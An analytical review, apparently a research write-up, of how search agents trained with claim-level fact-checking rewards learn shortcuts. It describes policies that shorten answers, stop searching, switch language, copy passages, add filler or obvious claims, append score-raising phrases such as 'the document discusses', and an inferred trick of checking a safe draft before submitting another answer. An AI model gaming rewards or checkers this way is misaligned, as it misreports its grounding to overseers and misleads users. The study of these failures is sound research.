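Meditron labelled 97–99% of the claims as neutral, whatever the passages contained. Neutral claims add nothing to $\varphi$, so the multiplier stayed close to 1 in every rollout. Ji and colleagues call this signal collapse and describe the training gradient as zero. The checker's contribution disappeared, but the gradient was not zero, because F1 and the format score still differed between rollouts.

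A lack of medical competence doesn't explain the collapse, since the same model judged 81.2% of claims correctly after training for the task. They trace it to three causes by repairing one thing at a time:

- The software cut the retrieved text to 256 tokens (word fragments), which left a sentence or two of evidence. A limit of 768 tokens raised the support rate from 0% to 35.7%.
- Splitting at sentences left several facts in one claim. Claims extracted by GPT-4o-mini raised the rate to 37.5%.
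- The label probabilities leaned towards "neutral" even with enough evidence and single-fact claims. Letting GPT-4o-mini give the verdicts raised the rate to between 65.6% and 77.5%.

On these figures, short evidence and biased scoring did the damage, and claim-splitting hardly mattered. But combining GPT-4o-mini's claims with Meditron's verdicts produces the hybrid checker, for which the main results give 75.8% instead of 37.5%. If the higher figure is right, claim-splitting was the largest cause and label-probability scoring was nearly harmless. The higher figure could also come from GPT-4o-mini grading the hybrid's answers, in which case it isn't evidence about Meditron's verdicts. The results for longer evidence also conflict, because another test in the paper lists a Meditron run with that repair and a support rate still at 0%. It is fairly clear that Meditron's signal collapsed, and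 it happened again when Llama-3.1-8B was the policy, but it is unclear how much each cause contributed.

The policy trained with Meditron as its fact-checker still wrote good answers, although Meditron had found support for none of their claims. GPT-4o-mini, grading the answers afterwards, found support for 80.1% of the claims. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the routine of checking, which led the policy to finish its answers in a readable form. About 99% of its answers had the required markers, compared with 59% for an agent that could only search, and its BERTScore was 0.595, compared with 0.537. If they are right, most of the measured improvement came from learning the format rather than from any reward for evidence.

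### The shortcuts under GPT-4o-mini

GPT-4o-mini's verdicts did vary, and the policy learned to get more favorable ones. Its average answer length fell from 394 characters to 130. Shorter answers make fewer claims that the checker can contradict, and a 130-character answer still gets the full format score. When asked whether eating psoriasis flakes could cause prion disease, the agent replied in one sentence that it may not, but that the person should avoid eating them. The checker counted this as one claim and passed it.

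The first countermeasure, the format penalty, brought the average answer length back up to 216 characters. The penalty applies only to answers that are under 50 characters or missing the markers, so it can't have affected a typical answer of 130 characters. Presumably many answers were far shorter than the average.

After that, 98% of samples contained no search, and the policy answered from memory. This is odd, because if the checker had treated claims without passages as neutral, the policy would have lost almost half its reward by giving up a support rate near 86%. Searching would add no reward only if GPT-4o-mini accepts plausible claims without a passage, which its instructions may have encouraged by penalising neutral verdicts. This is an inference, because Ji and colleagues do not report what reward such answers received in training. In their evaluation on one further test set, they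 counted answers without a search as having no support.

Next, the reward included a bonus of 0.1 for searching. The share of samples with a search rose to 96.6%, but answers shrank again, to 141 characters. The bonus is large relative to rewards of 0.2 to 0.4, and the policy gets it for searching, whether or not it uses the results.

The third change was a controller that classifies questions as easy, medium or hard and sets a budget for each level. It classifies them by surface features such as length, words like "why" and "how", clinical keywords and the number of question marks. The agent gets one search, one check and three turns for an easy question, and four searches, three checks and seven turns for a hard one. Under these budgets, 64.4% of the answers were in Chinese, although all the training data was in English.

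Ji and colleagues suggest that Chinese text was less likely to be marked as a contradiction, because the checking prompt assumed English, and that it got a comparable F1. The comparable F1 is hard to believe, since a Chinese answer shares almost no words with an English reference. The format score is a better explanation, because a long enough Chinese answer keeps a base reward of 0.167, against 0.217 for a typical English one. If the checker passed all its claims, the Chinese answer would get 0.333, and the English answer would need a $\varphi$ above 0.54 to score higher. Nobody has reported how GPT-4o-mini judged the Chinese answers.

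Finally, they added "Always respond in English" to the prompt and trained again from the start. The Chinese text disappeared, every answer had its markers, and BERTScore reached 0.601. But this agent averaged only 0.31 searches per question, so it answered at least 69% of questions without searching. The budgets caused this, because the controller also cut the Meditron agent from 0.81 searches per question to 0.30.

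The printed training algorithm has another gap, because it checks the final answer automatically only if the policy has checks left. On an easy question, a policy could use its single check on a draft containing one safe sentence, receive a $\varphi$ of 1, and then submit a different answer. The reward would use the draft's score, so the eight-claim answer above would earn 0.458 instead of 0.358. This is inferred from the algorithm, and nobody saw the policy do it.

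### Did each repair cause the next shortcut?

A plot of a single run with no countermeasures shows the checker's reward levelling off around step 50, answers shortening around step 60, searches falling away around step 110, and other languages appearing around step 140. The policy stopped searching without any format penalty and drifted out of English without any budgets, so those repairs were not needed to produce either shortcut. In the successive runs, closing one shortcut seemed to expose the next. The repairs may have hastened the shortcuts, but showing this would take runs with and without each repair, compared at the same step.

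The plot is also hard to reconcile with the test results. The agent without countermeasures made 0.94 searches per question at test time, although the plot shows searching dropping off by step 110 of a 377-step run. Perhaps the tested version came from an earlier step. Elsewhere, Ji and colleagues call the replay behind this plot "planned".

The fact-checker may not have been responsible at all, since a search agent can also learn to avoid answering from an ordinary outcome reward. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on short factual questions with F1 as the only reward. Training collapsed because the policy stopped giving answers, which scored 0, the same as a wrong answer. Subtracting 0.1 for a rollout without a search and 0.1 for one without an answer fixed this, and average exact match rose from 39.1% to 42.9%.

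GRPO can itself break down. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, found that the model's probability of producing correct responses can decline while its reward is still rising, until the updates grow uncontrollably. But in their runs, response length and the rate of valid searches hardly changed before the collapse, which doesn't match the medical agent's behavior. *SAAS* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained with GRPO on outcomes alone, searched on every question it could have answered from memory. Neither GRPO nor this base model seems to push an agent away from searching, so the checker's reward is the likelier cause.

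The case is weaker for the switch to Chinese. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) describes models that changed language during GRPO training on mathematics, with a reward for accuracy and no fact-checker. A small Qwen2.5 model trained on Thai problems went from writing 87% of its reasoning in Thai to 8%, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 68% as it switched to English, where it reasoned better. The medical agent switched away from English, the language of its questions and references, so the same explanation doesn't fit. A fault in how the checker treats Chinese is still a plausible but untested explanation.

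The agent trained against the classifier also showed some of these behaviors. On MEDIQA, a set of 85 questions that Ji and colleagues report separately, it made no searches.

### Does a moderate signal beat a strong one?

The classifier is labeled a moderate signal, with a support rate of 54.0%, and GPT-4o-mini a strong one, with a support rate of 86.1%. But the agent trained against the classifier had a higher BERTScore than the one trained against GPT-4o-mini (0.600 vs. 0.591).

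The agent trained with the classifier also did better on two benchmarks not used in training. It answered 58.3% of questions correctly against 52.1% on MIRAGE, a set of medical multiple-choice questions, and 8.4% against 6.2% on MedBrowseComp, which asks for short facts. It searched far more often on both. These results are the best evidence for the paper's conclusion, because accuracy is a more meaningful measure than similarity to a reference answer. The classifier's lead in F1, 0.215 to 0.184, is weaker evidence, because longer answers have more chances to share words with the references when those exceed 500 characters.

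These results come from one training run per checker. Ji and colleagues call the gap of 0.009 in BERTScore plausible noise and defend only the ordering. The model trained with the classifier did beat the one trained with GPT-4o-mini on all four test sets, but the same trained model answered all four, so one lucky run would raise all four scores. *QLPO* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.7 percentage points for GRPO across three random seeds on mathematics-style benchmarks. With that much spread, two single runs would often differ by 0.9 points by chance. Accuracy and BERTScore are different scales, so the comparison is only suggestive.

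BERTScore is also a poor measure of medical content. *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) asked seven models to write the conclusions of meta-analyses from abstracts of the original studies, and then again from versions of those abstracts with the factual claims reversed. A panel of language models scored the first set of conclusions at roughly 2.6 to 3.2 out of 5 and the second at about 1. The BERTScores of the two sets differed by at most 0.010, and six of the seven models scored as high or higher when working from the false abstracts. A BERTScore gap of 0.009 could therefore occur with a large difference in quality or with no difference at all.

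The Meditron run is the natural control for the claim about signal strength, because its checker gave practically no signal. It scored 0.599. In a second control, Ji and colleagues kept the checking routine but set $\alpha$ to 0, which removes $\varphi$ from the reward just as Meditron's neutral labels did. That run scored 0.576. The two policies saw different verdicts in their context, and the second run used the budget controller. Still, the rewards were almost the same, and the scores differ by 0.023, more than twice the gap on which the claim depends.

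They also varied the weight $\alpha$ for the two main checkers. They predicted that increasing it would steadily worsen BERTScore with GPT-4o-mini and that the classifier would be robust.

| $\alpha$ | Classifier | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.531 | 0.547 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.591 |
| 2 | 0.545 | 0.584 |

Neither prediction held. The score under GPT-4o-mini was lowest at the smallest weight, and the score under the classifier varied by up to 0.069. The score was higher under the classifier only at $\alpha=1$, the setting used in the main comparison. F1 did decline steadily under GPT-4o-mini, from 0.187 to 0.173, but it fell further under the classifier, from 0.220 to 0.142.

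Other base models don't rescue the ordering:

| Policy | Meditron | Classifier | Hybrid | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599 | 0.600 | 0.565 | 0.591 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.594 | 0.591 | 0.542 | 0.582 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.597 | 0.521 | 0.563 | 0.437 |

The agent trained against Meditron has the highest BERTScore in two rows and is 0.001 short of the highest in the other. Taken at face value, these scores favour the least useful checker. On Llama, the classifier gave a moderate support rate of 49.4%, but its agent scored much lower than Meditron's. The text lists that classifier run among those left for later, although the results include it. GPT-4o-mini's agent scored lowest on Llama because half of its answers lacked their markers.

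Qwen3-4B, trained with the classifier as its checker, reached a support rate of 85.3%, well inside the range that Ji and colleagues call strong, but showed none of the shortcuts. They respond that signal strength depends on the policy and checker together, and that a smaller model is capable of fewer shortcuts. Both may be true, but then a developer can't predict from a high support rate whether the shortcuts will follow, and allowing that prediction was the practical purpose of sorting checkers into moderate and strong.

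The repaired GPT-4o-mini run, at 0.601, also matches the classifier. Ji and colleagues list the repairs and the dependence on a paid service as drawbacks of GPT-4o-mini. Those are fair reasons to prefer the classifier, but they don't show that it trains a better agent.

The paper also argues that regularisation cannot prevent the shortcuts, because a KL penalty limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction. Its only evidence comes from varying $\alpha$, which changes the reward but not the penalty. It lists a single KL weight, 0.001, for all runs. In experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, the gold score rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, so distance matters even when the direction is eventually bad. A stronger penalty might have kept the agent searching and writing long answers.

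### Who graded the support rates?

The 54.0% and 86.1% figures are comparable only if the same checker produced both, and Ji and colleagues are inconsistent about whether it did. When discussing limitations, they write that GPT-4o-mini computed the support rate. But in the main results they attribute only the Meditron agent's 80.1% to GPT-4o-mini, which suggests that the classifier graded its own agent. One table also lists 80.1% for the classifier's agent, but that row looks like a copying error because it also repeats the Meditron agent's BERTScore and share of well-formed answers.

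The choice of grader greatly affects the score. The Meditron agent's answers scored 0% with one grader and 80.1% with the other. If the classifier graded its own agent, training on its verdicts added about 20 points by its own measure, since the run with $\alpha=0$ had a support rate of 34.5%. Training on GPT-4o-mini's verdicts added 6 points by GPT-4o-mini's measure, from 80.1% to 86.1%. On this reading, the classifier is the stricter grader, and "moderate" describes its standards more than the agent's grounding. The classifier may also have read less of the evidence, because it was trained on inputs of at most 256 tokens, while the retrieved text ran to 768.

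Several other support rates appear with two values:

| Run | One value | The other |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini with all repairs | 100% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3-4B with the hybrid | 53.2% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GPT-4o-mini | 87.2% | 82.0% |

Different graders or different versions of the agent could explain some of these. Until someone explains them, any particular support rate from this experiment is too uncertain to base an argument on.

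A straightforward way to avoid the problem is to run every checker on the same saved text. *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph* (2026) describes a model trained to write checklists that a checker uses to judge sentences in X-ray reports. The researchers saved every checklist from the evaluation and ran three checkers on the same files: the one used in training, a medical model from another family, and a fixed rule that uses no language model. Because the text was identical, any disagreement came from how the checkers interpreted it. If the classifier and GPT-4o-mini had both graded the saved answers of all four medical agents, it would be clear whether the agent at 86.1% used its evidence any better than the one at 54.0%.

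## How can an answer earn claim-level credit without being better grounded?

The medical agent learned to write short answers, but an answer can also gain credit by adding true but off-topic statements, repeating itself, merging facts about two people or, with some checkers, including a phrase with no content. Almost none of the evidence on these exploits comes from search agents. In some studies, the policy wrote from memory and only the checker looked for evidence. In others, the researchers gave the policy a fixed set of passages. These studies show what claim scores reward, but further argument is needed to establish which exploits a search agent would learn.

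### What VeriScore counts

Much of the evidence uses VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), a metric for evaluating long answers. A language model goes through the answer sentence by sentence and extracts the claims that evidence could confirm or refute, leaving out advice, opinions and fiction. Each claim is used as a Google query, and another model compares the claim with up to ten search results. The claim counts as supported only if the results support every part of it.

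Claims that the search results contradict get the same label as claims that they leave open. When human annotators checked 320 claims, they found only 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. Merging the two labels therefore matters little in an evaluation, but in training it gives a true statement that nobody has put online the same reward as a false one.

VeriScore combines the support rate, here called precision $P$, with a recall of $R=\min(S/K,1)$, where $S$ is the number of supported claims and $K$ is the median number of claims in answers of that kind:

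$$F_1@K=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

An answer that makes a single supported claim has a precision of 1, but with $K=20$ its recall is 0.05 and its $F_1@K$ is 0.095.

This score does not test relevance. An earlier metric, SAFE, did, but Song and colleagues dropped the relevance check after finding that it also threw out claims worth verifying. That was a reasonable choice for comparing models that had not been trained to raise the score, but it is much riskier when the score becomes a reward.

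### Saying less

An answer can earn more credit by leaving out doubtful claims. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to write long answers from fixed passages, without searching. The reward was the share of sentences that a version of MiniCheck accepted. On one test set, plain GRPO raised the reward from 87.1% to 98.9%, while the answers shrank from 74 words to 14 and exact match with the reference answers fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. This is a specification error, because even a checker that judges every remaining sentence correctly doesn't measure what the policy left out.

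*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same shortcut as a common failure in its experiments. When trained with a reward for making more claims than the original model, the new model gave longer answers but had the lowest accuracy on three factuality benchmarks.

In the extreme case, the policy makes no claims at all. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty et al., 2026) reproduces five methods for training models to be more factual. One of them, KnowRL, gives +2 for a correct short answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for declining to answer. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, its expected reward is $3p-1$, so declining gives a higher expected reward whenever $p<2/3$. In four of the paper's training runs, the policy ended up declining at least 97% of questions. In a run with the published settings,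 which include a supervised stage before the reinforcement learning, it declined only about 0.2%.

KnowRL's released model also declines often, and KnowRL's accuracy metric leaves out refusals. On 500 questions, the share declined rose from 10.2% to 93.0%. The number of correct answers therefore fell from nine to two, yet the reported accuracy rose from 2.00% to 5.71%.

Short answers can also rank first on precision when no reward caused the brevity. Another of the five methods, FAITH, had the highest precision on biographies in Amatya and colleagues' common benchmark, at 37.4% against 35.1% for the untrained model. Its answers were often a single word and contained an average of 0.4 supported claims. The brevity came from FAITH's supervised stage, which used short reference answers and cut the average biography from 274 words to 3, and reinforcement learning left it at 3. The result therefore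 shows that precision can be misleading, but not that a policy learned to exploit it.

Whether FAITH looks like the best method or the worst depends on how answers with no extractable claims are scored. On a second set of prompts, Alpaca-Fact, VeriScore could extract no claims from most of FAITH's answers. FAITH's precision is 10.1% if those answers count as zero and 78.1% if they are left out. The untrained model scored 61.8%.

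Training on precision does not always shorten answers. When Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on a precision reward, its average number of supported claims rose to 30.0, compared with 17.5 after their supervised stage and 23.5 in the original model. One likely reason is that Chen and colleagues used the smoothed average, which always rewards a further safe claim, whereas Pham and colleagues used the plain one. The experiments also differ in other ways, including the KL penalty that Chen and colleagues used. When Pham and colleagues added one, answers shrank only to 60 words, but refusals rose from 6.1% to 14.7%.

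### Copying the passages

A policy that has passages in front of it can also copy them. Under plain GRPO, the share of words that Pham and colleagues' model copied in runs of five or more rose from 38.8% to 72.8%. If copied sentences have a support rate of $s_c$, sentences the policy writes itself have a rate of $s_a$, and a share $\rho$ of the sentences are copies, the reward is

$$R=s_a+\rho\,(s_c-s_a).$$

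In an existing collection of answers, human annotators found that 12.2% of self-written sentences lacked support, compared with 1.9% of copied ones. At those rates, a policy that switched from writing every sentence itself to copying every sentence would gain 10.3 points of reward without becoming more reliable at writing from evidence.

Copying is a less clear-cut exploit than the others, since a quotation is about as well grounded as a sentence can be, and Pham and colleagues accept that verbatim quotation is desirable in some applications. Exact match fell, but the answers also lost four fifths of their length, so the fall isn't clear evidence that copying did harm. Better evidence comes from experiments with four models on five test collections. GRPO with a KL penalty raised the average reward from 83.5% to 92.7%, yet the trained models' answers had an overall win rate of about 43.5%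 against the untrained models' answers, as judged by two language models. Those runs combined copying with shorter answers and refusals, so the win rate doesn't isolate the effect of copying.

### True claims about something else

In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked their model "Who is Leon Wildes?" Its answer described Wildes as an immigration attorney, noted that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. The verdicts were right and the answer was detailed, but it contained almost nothing about Wildes. This is the same specification error as the extra search on Curie's prizes.

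They then trained the model with different combinations of three reward terms: precision, a bonus for detail, and a bonus for relevance. For the relevance bonus, the original model compared the new answer with one of its own, and the model in training earned a fixed amount if the new answer was judged better. The claim counts came from a parallel version of VeriScore that took under five seconds per answer instead of two minutes.

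| Reward (weights of detail and relevance) | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (0.01 and 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
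| All three (0.1 and 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The figures are averages over six benchmarks, and the win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's. The model rewarded for precision with detail did much better on both factuality measures than the one rewarded for precision with relevance. But GPT-4o preferred its answers to the original model's only 36.9% of the time, while it usually preferred the answers of the model rewarded for relevance. Chen and colleagues examined the answers behind the 36.9% win rate and found general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question.

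The relevance bonus lowered precision by only about 1.6 points and the number of supported claims by about one per answer. Most of the gain in precision therefore doesn't depend on irrelevant claims, or at least not on claims that GPT-4o objected to. A win rate measures overall preference, so it doesn't show how many claims were irrelevant.

The effect of the detail bonus is harder to explain. With a weight of 0.01, going from 30.0 to 38.3 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward, while the accompanying 4.8-point gain in precision adds about 0.05. So the model trained with the detail bonus also earned more precision reward than the model trained on precision alone. The bonus may have helped the policy discover safe general statements, or the two runs may have differed by chance. Chen and colleagues give one result for each reward and no measure of variation between runs. They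 also had no human validation, and VeriScore supplied both the reward and the final score, although it used different language models for the two.

Amatya and colleagues call supported but irrelevant claims "filler". Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a model they trained with Chen and colleagues' method replied that it had no information about him. It then said that garden designers consider the climate and the soil, and named three famous designers. This answer scored 0.93 on the precision term.

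The relevance bonus might not prevent this. Suppose the policy had attempted the biography. The untrained model's biographies contain about 28 claims, of which 35% have support. An answer like that earns about 0.34 for precision and at most 0.1 for relevance, less than half what the filler earns. The attempt would need a precision of about 86% to match the filler. An answer that only admits ignorance makes no claims, so it earns nothing for precision. The incentive to write filler is therefore strongest on the subjects the policy knows least about.

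Amatya and colleagues confirmed that the reward rises with the number of filler claims in a biography. They also rescored all five methods after a language model had removed the irrelevant claims:

| Model | Biographies | After filter | Alpaca-Fact | After filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.1% | 28.3% | 61.8% | 49.1% |
| Chen and colleagues' method, 400 steps | 34.2% | 30.1% | 62.4% | 47.1% |
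| FAITH | 37.4% | 37.2% | 10.1% | 9.7% |

For methods that answer at length, the filter lowered precision by 4–7 points on biographies and 11–15 points on Alpaca-Fact. No method substantially improved on the untrained model. Apart from the gain from FAITH's one-word answers, the only significant gain was 0.017 in filtered $F_1@K$ on biographies, from Chen and colleagues' method, and it was no longer significant when $K$ rose from 20 to 23.

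The reproduction ran for 400 steps, about a tenth of the published training, and adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. The average reward hardly moved, from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80. The run therefore can't show that the full method fails to improve factuality, and it does not refute Chen and colleagues.

For the same reason, it can't show that training causes filler. Amatya and colleagues describe the filler as reward hacking, but 36% of this model's biographies contained some, which is at the bottom of the range for methods that give long answers. The untrained model wrote about 1.4 supported but irrelevant claims per biography, compared with 1.1 for the trained one. On Alpaca-Fact, the trained model wrote slightly more, 4.4 compared with 4.0. Their results show that the reward function rewards filler and that language models write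 it even without being trained on that reward. Chen and colleagues' falling win rates provide the evidence that training increases it.

The size of the filter's effect depends on the model that judged relevance. Two of the researchers labeled 300 claims without seeing the automatic labels. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed the filter's decision for 99% of the claims it kept as relevant but only 55% of those it removed. The measured drops in precision are therefore upper limits, and the true effect could be closer to half as large. The same problem led Song and colleagues to drop SAFE's relevance check.

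In the audit, the two researchers agreed with 97% of VeriScore's acceptances and 65% of its rejections, so its mistakes were mostly rejections of supported claims. (The researchers agreed with each other on whether a claim was supported for only 78% of the claims, which shows how hard the task is.) Leniency therefore doesn't explain why filler earns credit, and a more accurate checker would still accept it.

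### Repeating and stating the obvious

The Curie draft had two supported claims out of four. If the policy added that Curie was a person, that she was born, that Warsaw is a city and that the Vistula is a river, six of its eight claims would be supported and the rate would rise from 0.50 to 0.75. Unlike filler about garden design, these statements are on topic, but they tell the reader nothing new.

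In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much claim-level credit a model can earn without being better grounded. They wrote a few sample biographies full of obvious statements and a few that repeated easy facts, had a model generate more in each style, and fine-tuned two models on the output. They then scored these models with FActScore, Min and colleagues' metric built on Wikipedia.

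| Model and style | FActScore | With Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral-7B, obvious | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral-7B, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2 is a far weaker model than Mistral-7B, but it easily outscored Mistral's normal biographies by stating obvious facts. Repetition worked less well for GPT-2, perhaps because a model must first generate a correct fact to repeat.

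The right-hand column uses Core, which selects the claims to verify. It never keeps two claims if one entails the other, so ten versions of "Biden is a human" count at most once. Among the sets that remain, it picks the one with the greatest total weight, where a claim $c$ weighs

$$w(c)=-\log P(c\mid H)$$

and $H$ is a list of statements true of nearly anyone, such as that the person exists or breathes. A claim that follows from the list has a probability near 1 and a weight near zero. A specific birth date has a low probability and so a high weight.

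These models learned the style from examples, so the experiment shows that obvious text scores well, but not that reinforcement learning would find it. Pham and colleagues provide some evidence on whether it would. They call a sentence vacuous if the checker accepts it with only the question as evidence, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. Plain GRPO slightly reduced the share of vacuous sentences, from 21.5% to 18.1%. When they penalized copying, the share rose to 67.4%, and the model declined 64.5% of questions. Those last two figures are close enough that many of the vacuous sentences may be refusals. Still, the policy seems to fall back on vacuous sentences when it can no longer copy.

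The policy may not need to repeat itself to get credit for the same information more than once, because the extractor can produce the redundant claims. Song and colleagues show that SAFE splits a description of Longwood House as one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world into four claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place." VeriScore avoids many such splits, but Amatya and colleagues found that it gave separate credit to two nearly identical claims that a woman was a community leader. In both cases the verdicts are correct but the score counts the same information more than once, so this is also a specification error.

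### Supported claims, false whole

Splitting an answer into claims discards the connections between them. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives the example of a generated biography that says Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia supports both dates, but the birth date is that of a swimmer and the death date is that of an American football figure. The biography treats them as one man and has a FActScore of 100%.

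Chiang and Lee collected 500 names shared by several people on Wikipedia and asked models to write a biography with citations for each name. The models did not choose the search queries, but were given the five best-matching passages for each name. For 300 of the biographies, human annotators grouped the facts that a reader would take to be about the same person and checked each group against a single person's page. Under this stricter rule, Llama-13b-chat's score fell from 94.8% to 78.4%, Tulu-13b's from 91.9% to 83.2%, and ChatGPT's from 98.3% to 92.1%. Llama's paragraphs read as being about one person but drew on facts about 1.7 people on average.

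The stricter rule also reversed the ranking of Llama and Tulu. Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, which raised its FActScore, while Tulu copied less and distinguished the people better. A reward that scores each claim separately would therefore have favored Llama, even though it misled readers more.

Correct facts can also form a false whole without any confusion over shared names. Chiang and Lee also give the example of a sentence that explains Tokyo's population of about 14 million by Mount Fuji being Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are correct, but they are unrelated. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) builds a benchmark from summaries of television scripts and books, rewritten so that each claim stays correct but the whole story becomes wrong.

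These are specification errors as long as the checker is given only isolated claims, because it judges each one correctly. If the extractor had produced "the Dick Hanley who was born in 1936 died in 1970", an accurate checker would have rejected it. Small claims keep a wrong birth year from being overlooked among true statements, as in the Curie draft, but they also separate a date from the person it belongs to.

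### Phrases that raise the score

All of these exploits would work on a perfect checker, but Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, found one that depends on the checker being wrong. They took the summaries that several automatic checkers scored highest and looked for word pairs unusually common in them. One result was the fragment "the document discusses", which contains no claim. They also tried a sentence stating that the summary entails information in the document.

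These phrases, submitted alone in place of a summary, scored over 0.2 higher than the real summaries on four of the six checkers, including MiniCheck. Adding them to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting a factual error did. In one hand-picked example, MiniCheck's score for the claim that water has a "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49.

Whether such a rise in the checker's score increases the reward depends on how the reward uses it. If a claim needs 0.5 to count as supported, a rise to 0.49 has no effect. If the reward includes the checker's confidence, as the medical agent's did, any rise could increase the reward. Claim extraction also affects what gets scored. VeriScore's extractor should discard "the document discusses" because it contains nothing to verify, but a system that treats every sentence as a claim would send it to the checker.

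The phrases barely changed the scores GPT-4o-mini gave when prompted to assess the summaries, but the model sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the document. When Ramprasad and Wallace gave it altered documents that contradicted well-known facts, it scored an unsupported but true summary above a supported one in about 3% of cases. With unaltered documents, it made the reverse mistake in 0.2% of cases. The effect is small, but it fits the suspicion that the medical agent stopped searching because GPT-4o-mini accepted plausible claims without a passage.

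Nobody in this study trained a policy against the checkers. But the phrases came from summaries that language models wrote, so a policy might produce them often enough for training to reinforce them.

### Which exploits should carry over to search agents?

Neither Chen and colleagues nor Amatya and colleagues trained policies that search, and Chen and colleagues leave search agents to future work. Search changes what a policy can put in an answer and how much it risks by including it. Some of the exploits depend on these changes more than others.

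Saying less should carry over to search agents almost unchanged, because a policy can leave a sentence out whatever the source of its evidence. Both the model with fixed passages and the medical search agent learned to do this. Copying should carry over too, and may get easier, because an agent that chooses its own queries can look for a page with a sentence that reads like an answer, while Pham and colleagues' model had to use the passages it was given.

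Filler is harder to predict because search could either reduce it or increase it. The Suarez and Wildes answers drifted off topic because the model knew little about their subjects, which an agent could have looked up. But search also makes filler safer to add, since each search returns several passages of statements that the checker will accept, while a model writing from memory risks an error with every added fact. I expect filler mainly when the search fails or the question is obscure, and more of it under a formula that rewards every safe claim than under a plain average.

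False wholes are the most worrying case for retrieval. Untrained models already produce them from ordinary search results, so training could reinforce an existing behavior. An agent asked which river runs through Marie Curie's birthplace could retrieve a page on Pierre Curie, who was born in Paris, and answer that it is the Seine. If the extracted claim is only "Curie was born in Paris", the passage supports it. The comparison of Llama and Tulu suggests that pressure to copy might make such mixtures more common, but none of these studies measured whether training on a claim score does this.

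An agent seems most likely to earn credit with obvious statements once a designer has blocked the easier routes, as happened with the penalty on copying. Whether content-free phrases earn credit depends more on the checker than on search. They are a realistic risk with a small classifier that reads whole sentences, and a much smaller risk with a prompted language model that extracts claims first.

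## Does rewarding evidence support make an agent use its evidence?

Three studies trained models with a reward for evidence support, and measured grounding rose in all of them. In two, an evaluator that had not supplied the reward also found an improvement. These results mostly show that answers and written reasoning fit the evidence better, which is a weaker property than using the evidence. An agent uses a passage if a different passage would have led it to a different answer, so an agent that searches only to confirm what it remembers is not using what it finds.

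### Rewarding what the agent writes between searches

*Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) added rewards to Search-R1 for the reasoning that an agent writes between searches. The rewards depend on whether each query follows from the reasoning before it, whether the reasoning after a search takes account of the passages, and whether the final answer follows from the last piece of reasoning. The resulting system, VERITAS, is the only one of the three whose policy searched during training.

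In one rollout, Search-R1 was asked what title Louisa Goldman's husband held. The passages named Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman as the parents of Walter Sachs, a partner at Goldman Sachs. The agent wrote that there was no information about her husband, repeated its query and answered "partner", which was her son's position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged that Search-R1's reasoning took account of the passages in 68.5% of cases on Natural Questions, a set of mostly simple questions, and 56.4% on HotpotQA, where the agent must combine facts. The agent's queries followed from its reasoning much more often (93.5% and 81.7%), so VERITAS does not reward the agent for this.

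Calling a large model throughout training would be slow and expensive. Xu, Wu and colleagues therefore had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label Search-R1's reasoning and trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 24,000 of the labels. This checker agreed with Claude on 89.9% of 3,000 other examples, and with one of the researchers on 91 of 100. To link the reasoning to the answer, the software looks for the answer's text in the last piece of reasoning. The full reward is

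$$R=\text{EM}+0.05\,I+0.02\,A,$$

where EM is exact match, $I$ is the checker's score and $A$ is the text match. Larger weights on $I$ or $A$ hurt performance. The version with $I$ but without $A$ did best:

| Test set | Exact match, Search-R1 | Exact match, VERITAS | Takes account of passages, Search-R1 | Takes account of passages, VERITAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 48.2% | 48.6% | 76.2% | 93.3% |
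| TriviaQA | 64.1% | 65.0% | 74.5% | 82.1% |
| PopQA | 45.0% | 46.3% | 69.5% | 81.9% |
| HotpotQA | 43.7% | 44.5% | 61.4% | 71.8% |
| 2Wiki | 38.1% | 42.3% | 34.9% | 35.4% |
| MuSiQue | 20.1% | 20.6% | 44.2% | 49.0% |
| Bamboogle | 42.5% | 45.6% | 65.1% | 74.4% |
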